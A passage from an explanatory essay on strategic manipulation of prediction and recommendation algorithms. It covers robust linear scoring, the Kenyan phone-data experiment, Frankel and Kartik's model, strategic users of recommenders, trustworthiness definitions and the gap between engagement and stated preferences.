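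and each firm reports *x*(1 + *β*/*c*). With a weight of 2 and *c* = 1, every firm triples its figure. A firm with a true value of 10 should get 20 points for it but gets 60, while a firm with a true value of 1 should get 2 and gets 6. The bias is 40 for one firm and 4 for the other, so no change to the intercept can remove it. Ridge and lasso constrain only the weights, but the bias now depends on each firm's true value too. A penalty still discourages exaggeration, but a penalty chosen to control noise will correct the bias only by luck.

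The learner needs a published weight *w* that gives the right points after firms have exaggerated in response to it:

*w* + *w*²/*c* = *β*

With *β* = 2 and *c* = 1, the solution is *w* = 1. Firms double their figures, and the firm with a true value of 10 gets 20 points. For a feature that counts against a firm, such as debt, the equation may have no solution. With *c* = 1, the left-hand side never falls below −1/4, because a harsher weight leads firms to hide more of their debt. If the correct weight on debt is −1, no published weight will reproduce it.

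Even when the learner corrects perfectly for exaggeration, everyone still wastes resources exaggerating, because anyone who stopped would get too low a score. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted this waste would choose a heavier ridge penalty than a learner that optimizes only for accuracy. Averaging the predictions of several models also reduces the waste. If the resources needed to exaggerate grow with the square of the exaggeration, averaging two models that would each provoke the same total waste cuts it by half, provided the models use entirely different features.

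Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general procedure for other kinds of cost. The learner takes a candidate set of weights, alters the training data to show what people would have done under those weights, and measures the error. It repeats this to search for the weights with the smallest error. However, it is difficult to find out what the costs are.

### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2026, as listed by EconPapers) estimated those costs for phone users in Nairobi and tested the resulting rules on them. They chose Kenya because lenders there use phone records to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. One swindler spent several months working out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

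Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans to research subjects, so they instead built an app that paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them. The study had 1,557 participants, and the app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of their phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location.

The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, participants got a flat payment however they used their phones, so these weeks showed their sincere behaviour. In "simple" weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The change in behaviour per extra cent gave an estimate of 1/*c*. In "complex" weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

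Texts were by far the cheapest of the main behaviours to fake. The last column of this table converts the team's cost estimates into the weekly response that their model implies for a typical user:

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* (cents per action²) | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
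| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Participants found it harder to alter complicated statistics, such as how much their number of texts varied from day to day. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average, but most of the variation had no visible cause, so the team treated it as random noise when fitting its rules.

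The team also checked whether costs were quadratic, in which case behaviour should change in proportion to the payment. It roughly did, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards. Some rewards also affected other behaviours. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The team could not measure most of these side effects precisely and left them out of the final rules.

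They then fitted two rules to predict each characteristic, one using ordinary lasso and the other, the *robust rule*, allowing for the expected gaming. The ordinary rule for income rewarded making calls and, slightly, receiving texts, but deducted 0.40 shillings for each text sent. The robust rule cut this deduction to 0.11 shillings, replaced received texts with evening texts, and barely changed the reward for calls.

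### What happened when people saw the rules

In the complex weeks, the team randomly assigned people to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or explained it. People who got the explanation saw how much each behaviour would earn or lose them and could try out different numbers on a calculator. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, a measure of how far payments typically were from what people's true characteristics called for. The figures combine eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status.

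| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from control weeks, with no gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, explained to users | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Explaining the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The robust rule, when explained, had an error only 9.3% above that of the ordinary rule when kept secret. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this second figure at about 8%. Neither figure is precise. The standard error of the 9.3% is 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

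When people knew the rules, the robust rule had an 11% lower error than the ordinary rule across all characteristics, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, its error was 5% lower, which was not significant. The rules were weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores.

The choice of characteristics probably made the average advantage look larger than it would be elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially. One was the number of texts a person sent in their first week, which is very easy to fake. The team also used preliminary cost estimates in the live test, and a coding error affected most of the test. They later calculated that the median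 rule they deployed still offered 90% of the improvement expected from the final version.

Even so, the experiment weakens the worst-case argument for treating behaviour as sincere. The robust rule's error was only 8 cents higher in control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game the rules, and 51 cents lower when people knew the rules. If those are the only two possibilities, the robust rule is better on average whenever the chance of informed gaming exceeds about 14%. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot had no such advantage, perhaps because it relied on a theory of how people teach, whereas the robust rule relied on measurements of how the Kenyan participants responded to payments.

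The alternatives did worse than the robust rule in simulations that used the Kenyan cost estimates. Retraining came close after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than before any retraining. Dropping the most easily faked behaviours made the rule harder to game but also discarded useful evidence, and in some cases none of the remaining behaviours were predictive enough for lasso to use.

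### The noisy-response objection

All of this assumes that the learner is roughly right about how people respond. Most work on strategic classification assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue that rules designed for such people are brittle and can be harmful.

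In the lending example, perfect responses would leave nobody with a score between 60 and 70 and a crowd at exactly 70. Real data often lack such sharp jumps. Suppose one applicant in ten never games the score, perhaps because they don't know how. With the bar at 70, the lender rejects the sincere applicants between 60 and 70, all of whom it wants. If it refits its rule, it will lower the bar to 60. Applicants between 50 and 60 will then raise their scores to 60, and the next refit will raise the bar again. If sincere scores are evenly spread, no bar is stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, more generally, that the stable points found under perfect responses can disappear when any fraction of people, however small, respond imperfectly.

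The harm falls on qualified people. With the bar at 70, an applicant with a sincere score of 60 must spend $100 to get a loan worth $100 to them. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the cost to qualified people of being accepted the *social burden*. They prove that, among the rules that are optimal under a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the rule for perfect responses has the highest social burden. A learner that overestimates gaming therefore sets its bar too high, which may shut out qualified people who game less than predicted.

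In the *noisy response* model, each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. These errors smooth out the jumps, make stable points less fragile and lower the social burden of the best rule.

The Kenyan data are also noisy. When Björkegren and colleagues kept the rules secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the unprofitable direction. When participants knew the rules, about 75% went in the profitable direction, but only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount.

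### How well the method survives wrong assumptions

Defenders of the method can answer that much of the objection concerns pass-or-fail decisions. In Kenya, payments rose gradually with the score, so people had no reason to aim for a score just above a cutoff. Gradual payments also make confusion about the rule less harmful. If users care only about their average earnings and are right about the rule on average, their mistakes cancel out and the average response is the same as if they knew the rule exactly.

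The method can also allow for noise, meaning unexplained variation in people's ability to game. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues tested their model with different amounts of it. Without noise, the model ranked the performance of the explained rules about as poorly as a model that assumes nobody responds. It did much better with a moderate amount and worse again with too much. This suggests that much of the method's success comes from allowing for noise.

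The cost estimates do not seem to need great precision either. In simulations for the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues' method could still beat the standard ones when some of the costs were wrong. The team later used costs from a survey that asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs from the experiment. A rule for income built on them still achieved about four fifths of the predicted improvement, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none. These predictions come from the team's own model of behaviour, so they do not show what happens when the form of that model is wrong.

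The live test gives some evidence on that second kind of error. The model predicted that explaining the ordinary rules would raise their typical error to $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02 and the actual figure was $4.13. The model greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the ordinary rules, but it still led the team to better ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method may work mainly by avoiding weights that would lead to heavy gaming, which does not require exact predictions.

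This answers the objection fairly well for scores and payments that change gradually, but less well for a lender with a pass mark, because a lender that overestimates gaming will set the pass mark too high.

### Learning responses from ordinary data

Few learners can pay 1,557 people to change their habits for months. The 2026 appendix describes two ways to estimate responses with fewer resources. In one, a learner that already uses a rule randomly varies the rule's weights and infers from the resulting behaviour what people would do sincerely. These estimates are more sensitive to errors in the model because the learner never observes sincere behaviour directly.

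The other method is for learners that see each person only once, such as a lender whose customers each apply for one loan. It compares people who faced different incentives instead of following the same people over time. To test it, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew a single week for each participant from their own data. Averaged over many draws, the estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original estimates. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates for different behaviours range over more than twelve orders of magnitude. Estimates of how much technical skill helped people fake their behaviour varied widely from draw to draw. A single round of data may therefore be enough to learn which behaviours are easy to fake, but not which people find it easy.

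A large platform is well placed to use such methods because it can run different algorithms for different users and compare what they do. But the estimator also requires two kinds of information that the Kenyan team had. The team knew the correct answer for each person in their training data, because participants had reported their incomes in a survey and taken an intelligence test. The team also knew that participants wanted a larger payment. A music service has no such record of its listeners' tastes, and listeners manage their feeds for different reasons. The service could run experiments to measure how often people skip a song under each version of the algorithm, but it would still have to work out what each listener was trying to achieve.

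## The case for reducing the reward for strategic behaviour

A music service could change its recommendation rule so that listeners gain little by pretending, rather than try to work out what each listener wants to achieve. If skipping a guilty pleasure no longer improved the feed, listeners would skip only the songs they did not want to hear, and the service could again interpret skips that way.

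This view overlaps with the previous one. Björkegren and colleagues' robust rule also cut the weight on behaviour that was easy to fake, and a learner needs some idea of how users respond before it can decide how far to cut. But a learner that models users accepts strategic behaviour and corrects for it, while the aim here is to reduce how much of it there is to correct.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

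Frankel and Kartik make the argument with a model of a single behaviour. Each user has a *natural action* *η*, which is what they would do sincerely, and a *gaming ability* *γ*, which is how strongly they respond to incentives. The learner wants to know *η* and gives each user a score that rises by *β* for every unit of the behaviour. Users then do

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *m* reflects how easy the behaviour is to manipulate in general, or how much is at stake. For a search engine, *η* is a site's relevance, *γ* is its owner's skill at search engine optimisation, and *x* is what the engine finds on the page. The formula is the same as the response to quadratic costs in the last section, except that it splits 1/*c* into a part that everyone shares and a part that differs between users.

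The learner's loss is the average squared gap between the score and *η*, and it has two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the learner made the best linear use of the behaviour it sees. *Misallocation loss* is the extra error from using that behaviour in some other way.

Suppose that *m* is 1, that *η* and *γ* are independent, and that each has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The score then misses *η* by

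*β*(*η* + *βγ*) − *η* = *β*²*γ* − (1 − *β*)*η*

and the average squared miss is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing real differences between users, and the second is the loss from gaming. The figures below follow from the model and are not measurements.

| Rule | Weight *β* | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
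| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point of retraining | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A naive learner chooses a weight of 1, which would be right if users kept doing *η*. Once users respond to that weight, the learner does no better than one that ignores the data. Retraining until the rule stops changing lowers the loss to 0.32, and a learner that can commit to a weight of 0.59 lowers it to 0.29.

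In this model, the learner can always improve on the fixed point by cutting the weight by a small enough amount. Misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so a small cut barely raises it. The cut also reduces gaming, which lowers information loss roughly in proportion to the size of the cut. Frankel and Kartik prove the stronger result that the best weight overall is lower than the weight at any fixed point with a positive weight.

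The improvement is modest, though. In the example, retraining removes about two thirds of the naive learner's loss, and commitment then removes only 9% of what is left. When *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least 79% of the fixed-point weight. Users may gain more than the learner. If the effort of gaming rises with the square of the change in behaviour, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 saves them a quarter of that effort.

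### When retraining settles

If the current weight is *β*, the weight that best fits the resulting data is

1/(1 + *m*²*β*²)

With *m* = 1, the learner's weight starts at 1, moves to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. With *m* = 3, it moves from 1 to 0.1, then to 0.92 and 0.12, and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, gaming makes the data so noisy that the next refit cuts the weight to near zero. Users then have little reason to game, so the data look reliable and the following refit raises the weight again. The weight stops settling and starts cycling at *m* = 2, which fits the general theorem that retraining converges only if users react mildly.

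The cycle is much worse than ignoring the data. The loss is about 5.2 in the rounds with a high weight and 0.76 in the others. A learner that commits to a weight of 1/3 loses 0.56. But a retraining learner could also escape the cycle by changing its weight in smaller steps. It would then reach the fixed point at a weight of 0.40 and lose 0.60, so commitment would again have only a small advantage.

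The learner can subtract gaming that is equal for everyone, as in the last section, and retraining does this without a model of how users respond. If *γ* and *m* are both 1 for every user, the naive rule scores everyone one point too high. The first refit subtracts that point and leaves the slope unchanged, so nobody's behaviour changes and the scores are exactly right.

### When gaming is itself informative

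The benefit of commitment can be much larger when gaming ability and type are related. Suppose that the sellers of the worst products buy the most fake reviews, so that each unit of weight on ratings closes a quarter of the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers. A weight of 2 closes half the gap and doubles what remains, so every seller gets exactly the right score. A weight of 4 closes the whole gap, so all sellers look the same. If ratings are slightly easier to manipulate than this, and the link between bad products and fake reviews is slightly imperfect, the only fixed point of retraining is close to 4. Retraining then leads to nearly useless scores, while commitment gives nearly perfect ones. The best weight in this case is below the fixed point but above the naive weight of 1, so a lower weight is not always better.

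Sometimes the learner also wants to know *γ*. A college, for example, may value the ability to prepare for a test as well as the knowledge the test is meant to measure. If *m* is 1 and gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the college values, the optimal weight on the test in Frankel and Kartik's model is *higher* than the fixed-point weight.

The basic argument works for people who want a benefit they do not qualify for, since their gaming is mostly noise to the learner. It works less well for the punk fan, whose false thumbs-up helped the service. Shrinking the effect of every thumbs-up would only make that fan's feed worse. For users like this, the learner has to remove the reason for the false report.

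### Why minority users exaggerate

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies a platform whose only aim is to please its users. New users go through a *cold start*, a trial period in which the platform shows them a random mix of videos and counts how many of each kind they watch. It then chooses one kind and recommends only that kind. Users gain 1 from watching a video they like, lose 1 from watching one they dislike, and get nothing from skipping.

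A platform that anticipates how users will respond, and commits to the best rule on that basis, can never do worse than one that ignores their response, because it could always adopt the same rule. But it needs to know how common each type of user is, and it can't get this directly from data that users have already shaped.

The following numbers adapt an example of theirs. There are three kinds of video, each making up a third of the cold start:

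| | Majority-interest videos they like | Mainstream videos they like | Minority-interest videos they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority viewers (55%) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority viewers (45%) | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The cold start is so short that many people finish it without watching anything, and users care twice as much about later recommendations as about the cold start. Suppose the platform recommends minority-interest videos to anyone who has watched at least one of them or has watched nothing, and majority-interest videos to everyone else.

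Minority viewers do better to skip every mainstream video during the cold start, including the ones they would enjoy. Watching the ones they like would be worth 0.3 on average, but there is a 19% chance that they would then finish with a mainstream video on their record and no minority-interest one. The platform would then classify them as majority viewers, and the average loss from this risk is 0.35.

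The platform never sees a minority viewer watch anything mainstream, so it concludes that they dislike such videos and that anyone who watches one must belong to the majority. Its rule is the best one for the data it gets. But it can't discover from its own records that showing mainstream videos to everybody would please both groups nine times out of ten and leave nobody with a reason to pretend.

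Minority viewers may also watch too much. Suppose the platform instead gives majority-interest videos to people who have watched nothing. A minority viewer who watches only the minority-interest videos they like has a 26% chance of getting more of them. Also watching the minority-interest videos they dislike raises this chance to 28%, which is just enough to make up for the displeasure. Haupt and colleagues describe minority users who watch both, and so act more stereotypically than their tastes warrant.

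Users and the platform both want good recommendations, but the platform judges each user against the others. Once most minority viewers avoid mainstream videos, a minority viewer who watches even one looks like a member of the majority, so each viewer who exaggerates adds to the pressure on the rest to do the same. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the others in the group behaved sincerely.

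### Three changes to the recommender

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes that require only limited knowledge of what users are like.

The platform could *over-represent minorities*, treating them as somewhat more common than they are in its data, for example by duplicating some of their records in its training data. It would then show minority-interest videos more often to viewers with ambiguous records, so minority viewers could watch some mainstream videos with less risk. However, more majority viewers would get videos they do not like.

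The platform could also switch on an *incognito mode* automatically for certain videos and tell users that watching them will not affect later recommendations. Mainstream videos suit this because nearly everyone likes them, so watching them reveals little about the viewer. Minority viewers could then enjoy them during the cold start. But the platform would have less evidence about its users, and in Haupt and colleagues' example it might stop recommending minority-interest videos to people who have watched nothing.

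The remaining option is to change what the cold start contains. The ideal video is one that viewers enjoy and that also separates the groups. Such videos may be hard to find, because videos that please everybody tend to reveal the least about viewers.

Each change reduces what users gain by pretending, but it also lowers the platform's accuracy or some users' enjoyment. The case for these changes is purely theoretical so far, and it assumes that the platform's goals match its users'.

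Sincere behaviour can also produce poor recommendations for a minority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that summarises everyone's ratings by a few underlying patterns and drops those that contribute little to its overall accuracy. If the majority and the minority like entirely different things, truthful ratings can lead the recommender to drop the minority's tastes altogether. Majority users then get their favourite items, while minority users get popular items they do not like. In this analysis, majority users can fix the problem by strategically giving higher ratings to items the minority prefers, so that the recommender keeps the minority's pattern. A platform that discouraged this behaviour without improving its model would leave the minority worse off.

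### Trustworthy algorithms

A good rule therefore has to do more than discourage pretence. Cen and colleagues build this into a definition in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* for a particular user if it meets two conditions:

1. No strategy gives the user a higher long-run payoff than sincere behaviour.
2. Sincere behaviour gives the user a long-run payoff of at least *κ*.

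The payoff accounts for the effort of pretending, so a platform can meet the first condition even if pretending would slightly improve the feed. If the platform might settle on any of several beliefs about the user, both conditions refer to the worst one.

The first condition alone is too weak. A service that plays only songs the listener hates would satisfy it, because pretending would not help. The number *κ* measures how well the service treats people who do not pretend, and users may leave for a rival that offers a higher *κ*.

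The horror fan's service fails the first condition. Suppose this viewer likes every horror film and three comedies in ten, and gains 1 from each film they like. Sincere clicks lead to a half-comedy feed worth 0.65 per recommendation, while ignoring comedies leads to a feed worth nearly 1. Unless ignoring comedies takes a lot of effort, the service is not trustworthy for this viewer at any *κ*.

The service may see no reason to fix this, because it also gets more clicks when the viewer pretends. The problem arises when it wants to change its algorithm. Suppose it uses past clicks to predict what would happen if it showed fewer violent films. The horror fan has never clicked on a comedy, so the service expects to lose most of this viewer's clicks. But the viewer might start clicking on the comedies they had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even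 if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the service's models are detailed enough to describe any user closely. If users are sincere, the service can make its predictions as accurate as it likes by using more detailed models.

A platform that plans to reuse its data therefore has a selfish reason to be trustworthy. This reason is weaker if the platform rarely changes its algorithm or its users have nowhere else to go.

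### Choice and feedback

Cen and colleagues make two practical proposals. One is to let users choose between several algorithms, as Twitter did by offering personalised, chronological and trending feeds. The horror fan could pick a horror feed and click on comedies elsewhere without affecting the horror recommendations. Someone who needs formal wear for one event could switch to a different feed for a day, which is more reliable than having the shop guess why they are looking at suits.

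However, choosing a feed is also behaviour. If the platform uses the choice to adjust the other feeds, users have to think ahead again. The proposal works best when the platform doesn't use what it learns from one feed to adjust another.

The other proposal is to give users an easy way to tell the platform that it has misunderstood them. The platform then learns where its models are wrong, and users can correct their feeds without faking their clicks. The design matters a lot, though. The punk fan's thumbs-up was also feedback, but it was false because the same button had to mean both "I like this song" and "play more punk". Separate buttons would have let this listener answer both honestly.

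*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) offers some theoretical support for feedback that takes users little effort. In its model, a platform tries to maximise watch time. Some users prefer useful videos but lose track of time once they start a tempting one, and they control only whether they start. If they watch a tempting video for 20 minutes on average and a useful one for 5, they have to refuse more than three quarters of the tempting videos before the platform has any reason to show useful ones instead. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Users who look far enough ahead will do this, and the rest will keep being shown tempting videos.

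Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and only tells the platform that the user is not interested. Users no longer have to turn down videos to show this, and they need much less foresight to get the feed they want. As with education in Spence's labour market, the signal is informative because it takes effort to send. The platform in this model makes no promises to its users and still maximises only viewing time, so the approach may work where users have little trust in the platform.

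### Whether the learner can keep its promise

Most of the other proposals depend on the learner keeping a promise that it has a reason to break. In the example with *m* = 1, a weight of 0.59 discourages enough gaming to make the data more reliable, so the weight that best fits them is then 0.74. If the learner switches to 0.74 before users notice, its loss falls from 0.29 to 0.26. Once users adapt, the loss rises to 0.37, and further retraining takes it to the fixed point at 0.32. This can happen to an honest company that refits its models routinely, as most do.

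One solution is to have an intermediary score the data. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, considers an intermediary that sees a person's behaviour and passes only a single score to the decision-maker. His example is FICO, the company behind the main American credit score. The intermediary gives some features less weight than the data would justify, to discourage gaming, and gives others more weight so that the scores are still right on average. A lender would want to reweight the features if it could see them separately, but it sees only the score, so its best option is to accept it.

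This is only partial protection. In Ball's linear model it does nothing when there is just one feature, because the lender can then work out that feature exactly from the score. The gains can also be tiny. One of his examples has two equally informative features, with twice as much variation in people's ability to fake the second. Working it through gives a squared error of 0.3770 if the lender sees both features, 0.3765 if it sees only the best score, and 0.3747 if it can commit to a rule of its own. Ball proves that commitment always helps when people differ in their ability to fake each feature, but a lender might reasonably decide that an improvement of less than 1% is not worth the effort.

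Competition is a harder problem. Suppose many small banks all use a weight of 0.59. Borrowers respond to the market as a whole, so no single bank affects how much they game. A bank that moves to 0.74 cuts its own loss from 0.29 to 0.26 at its rivals' expense. The others have the same incentive, so they all end up at the fixed point, with a loss of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of colleges that use test scores, and suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening. Their advice is more practical for a company such as Google, because website owners adapt to its rule in particular. A dominant platform may therefore be able to make better use of manipulable data than a competitive market can.

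Users also have to believe the promise. If the learner lowers its weight to 0.59 but people keep gaming as they did at 0.68, its loss is 0.33, slightly more than if it had promised nothing. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues suggests that people respond to what they hear about an algorithm. But on a real platform, they also judge by their own experience. Someone who once watched one wedding video and then saw little else for a month may not believe a notice that says their viewing no longer counts.

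The definition of κ-trustworthiness depends on what users would actually gain or lose. Cen and colleagues deliberately set aside how trustworthy a platform seems. A platform could therefore meet both conditions and still collect insincere data from users who have not realised that pretending no longer helps. Promises should work better when users can check them. Users of a chronological feed, for instance, can see from the order of the posts that their clicks have not changed it.

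## The case against engagement as a measure of preference

Clicks could mislead a learner even if every user believed the platform's promises and clicked sincerely, because people do things they do not endorse. For example, someone might watch short videos until one in the morning when they meant to stop at eleven.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. The host means well, and the platform in the paper's model likewise aims only to please its users. It goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do.

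### Two selves in one session

A user in this model scrolls through items one at a time. Their impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. This happens with probability *p*, the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise the reflective self, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

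The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.

While the reflective self wants more, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Therefore

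average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and compare three feeds:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
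| Richer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that tests the moreish feed against the plain one will see sessions grow from five items to nine. If it takes this as a sign of satisfaction, it will adopt a feed that gives the user a fifth of the value. It can't detect the mistake from average session length, because the richer feed, which is better, also produces sessions of nine items.

If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow to ten items at *p* = 5/6, where the user's net value is zero. Beyond that point the user quits, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net value. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

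But engagement is not always a bad guide, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If *v* is 2 + *p* instead of 2, some moreishness is good for the user. Net value peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, when sessions last more than 14 items and net value is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while offering less per item, like a long series of tutorials when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have similar value, maximising engagement is nearly the best policy. But a platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether its content meets these conditions.

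The model is based on the debatable assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. An evening spent watching silly videos was not necessarily a mistake just because the viewer thinks so the next morning.

### Two gaps in the same data

Users with inconsistent preferences do things they don't endorse. Strategic behaviour is a separate problem between the user and the learner, because the user acts to influence what the learner infers. One click or skip can reflect both problems.

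A viewer who skips a celebrity gossip video may find gossip dull, or may enjoy it but fear that playing one video will fill their feed with others they won't be able to stop watching. In the second case, the skip is strategic, but it is better evidence of what the viewer wants on reflection than a sincere click would be.

This is a problem for the remedies in the last two sections, because both recover the sincere behaviour that this viewer was trying to overrule. A learner with a good model of strategic behaviour might infer that the viewer would have watched the video if it had no effect on later recommendations, and so recommend more gossip. If the viewer were instead promised that the learner would ignore their response, they would have one less reason to resist watching.

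### How much foresight steering takes

The gossip viewer is trying to steer the platform, and Shirali calculates how far ahead such a user has to look. The platform still maximises viewing time, and users still decide only whether to start a video. Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to this user and a useful one is worth 10. Most other users are happy with tempting videos, so the platform offers those first.

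If the user refuses one, they get nothing this time. But only users with their tastes ever refuse, so the platform recognises them and offers useful videos from then on. Let *γ* be the weight that the user gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it. The two strategies are then worth

always accepting: 8 + 8*γ* + 8*γ*² + … = 8/(1 − *γ*)

refusing tempting videos: 0 + 10*γ* + 10*γ*² + … = 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*)

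Refusing is better if *γ* is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of recommendations that the user takes into account. Here it has to be more than 5. In general it must exceed

value of useful video / (value of useful video − value of tempting video)

If the tempting video were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 recommendations ahead to turn it down. Someone who looked only ten ahead would accept it, and would then lose half a point on every recommendation for as long as they used the service. A user with enough foresight would lose only once, by declining the video.

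The "not interested" button from the last section shortens this horizon less when the tempting videos are harder to resist. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.5, useful videos hold the user for 5 minutes, and tempting videos are worth 8. If the tempting videos hold the user for 20 minutes, the required horizon falls only from 5 to 4.25. If they hold the user for 6.25 minutes, it falls to about 2.

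Users do not have to make this sacrifice if enough people share their tastes, because the platform then expects refusals and offers useful videos from the start. But the same person may want different things at different times. Shirali's example is a listener who wants calm music at work and a favourite but distracting singer in the evening. The model also assumes that users know what each video is worth to them, so steering is probably harder in practice.

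### Asking people

A platform could spare users this work by asking them what they want. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They also designed a feed for an imaginary user, which they judged more satisfying and of higher quality than a feed built to maximise engagement. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who showed no gap between words and behaviour, so their study cannot show how common the gap is. Choosing a feed for someone else is also easier than sticking to it oneself when tired.

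Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives evidence from a much larger group. Each day, Facebook asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules for inferring interest classed a video as a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63.2% of the time. It also identified 66.1% of the true matches, while the earlier rules identified 45.4%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

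This suggests that a platform can give people more of what they say interests them without losing engagement. But the model's inputs include Facebook's existing predictions of user behaviour, so it reinterprets engagement data rather than replacing it. Interest also differs from endorsement. The gossip viewer could truthfully answer that gossip matches their interests very well and still want less of it.

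Platforms commonly survey users about single items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used such surveys. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

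Another option is to ask users about the whole feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds generated from interviews about what participants wanted to see. Participants preferred these to a baseline feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Another group specified their preferences manually in a structured format. They preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, which was not a significant difference. People may therefore need help turning their wishes into a feed they like.

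### Quality ratings and retention

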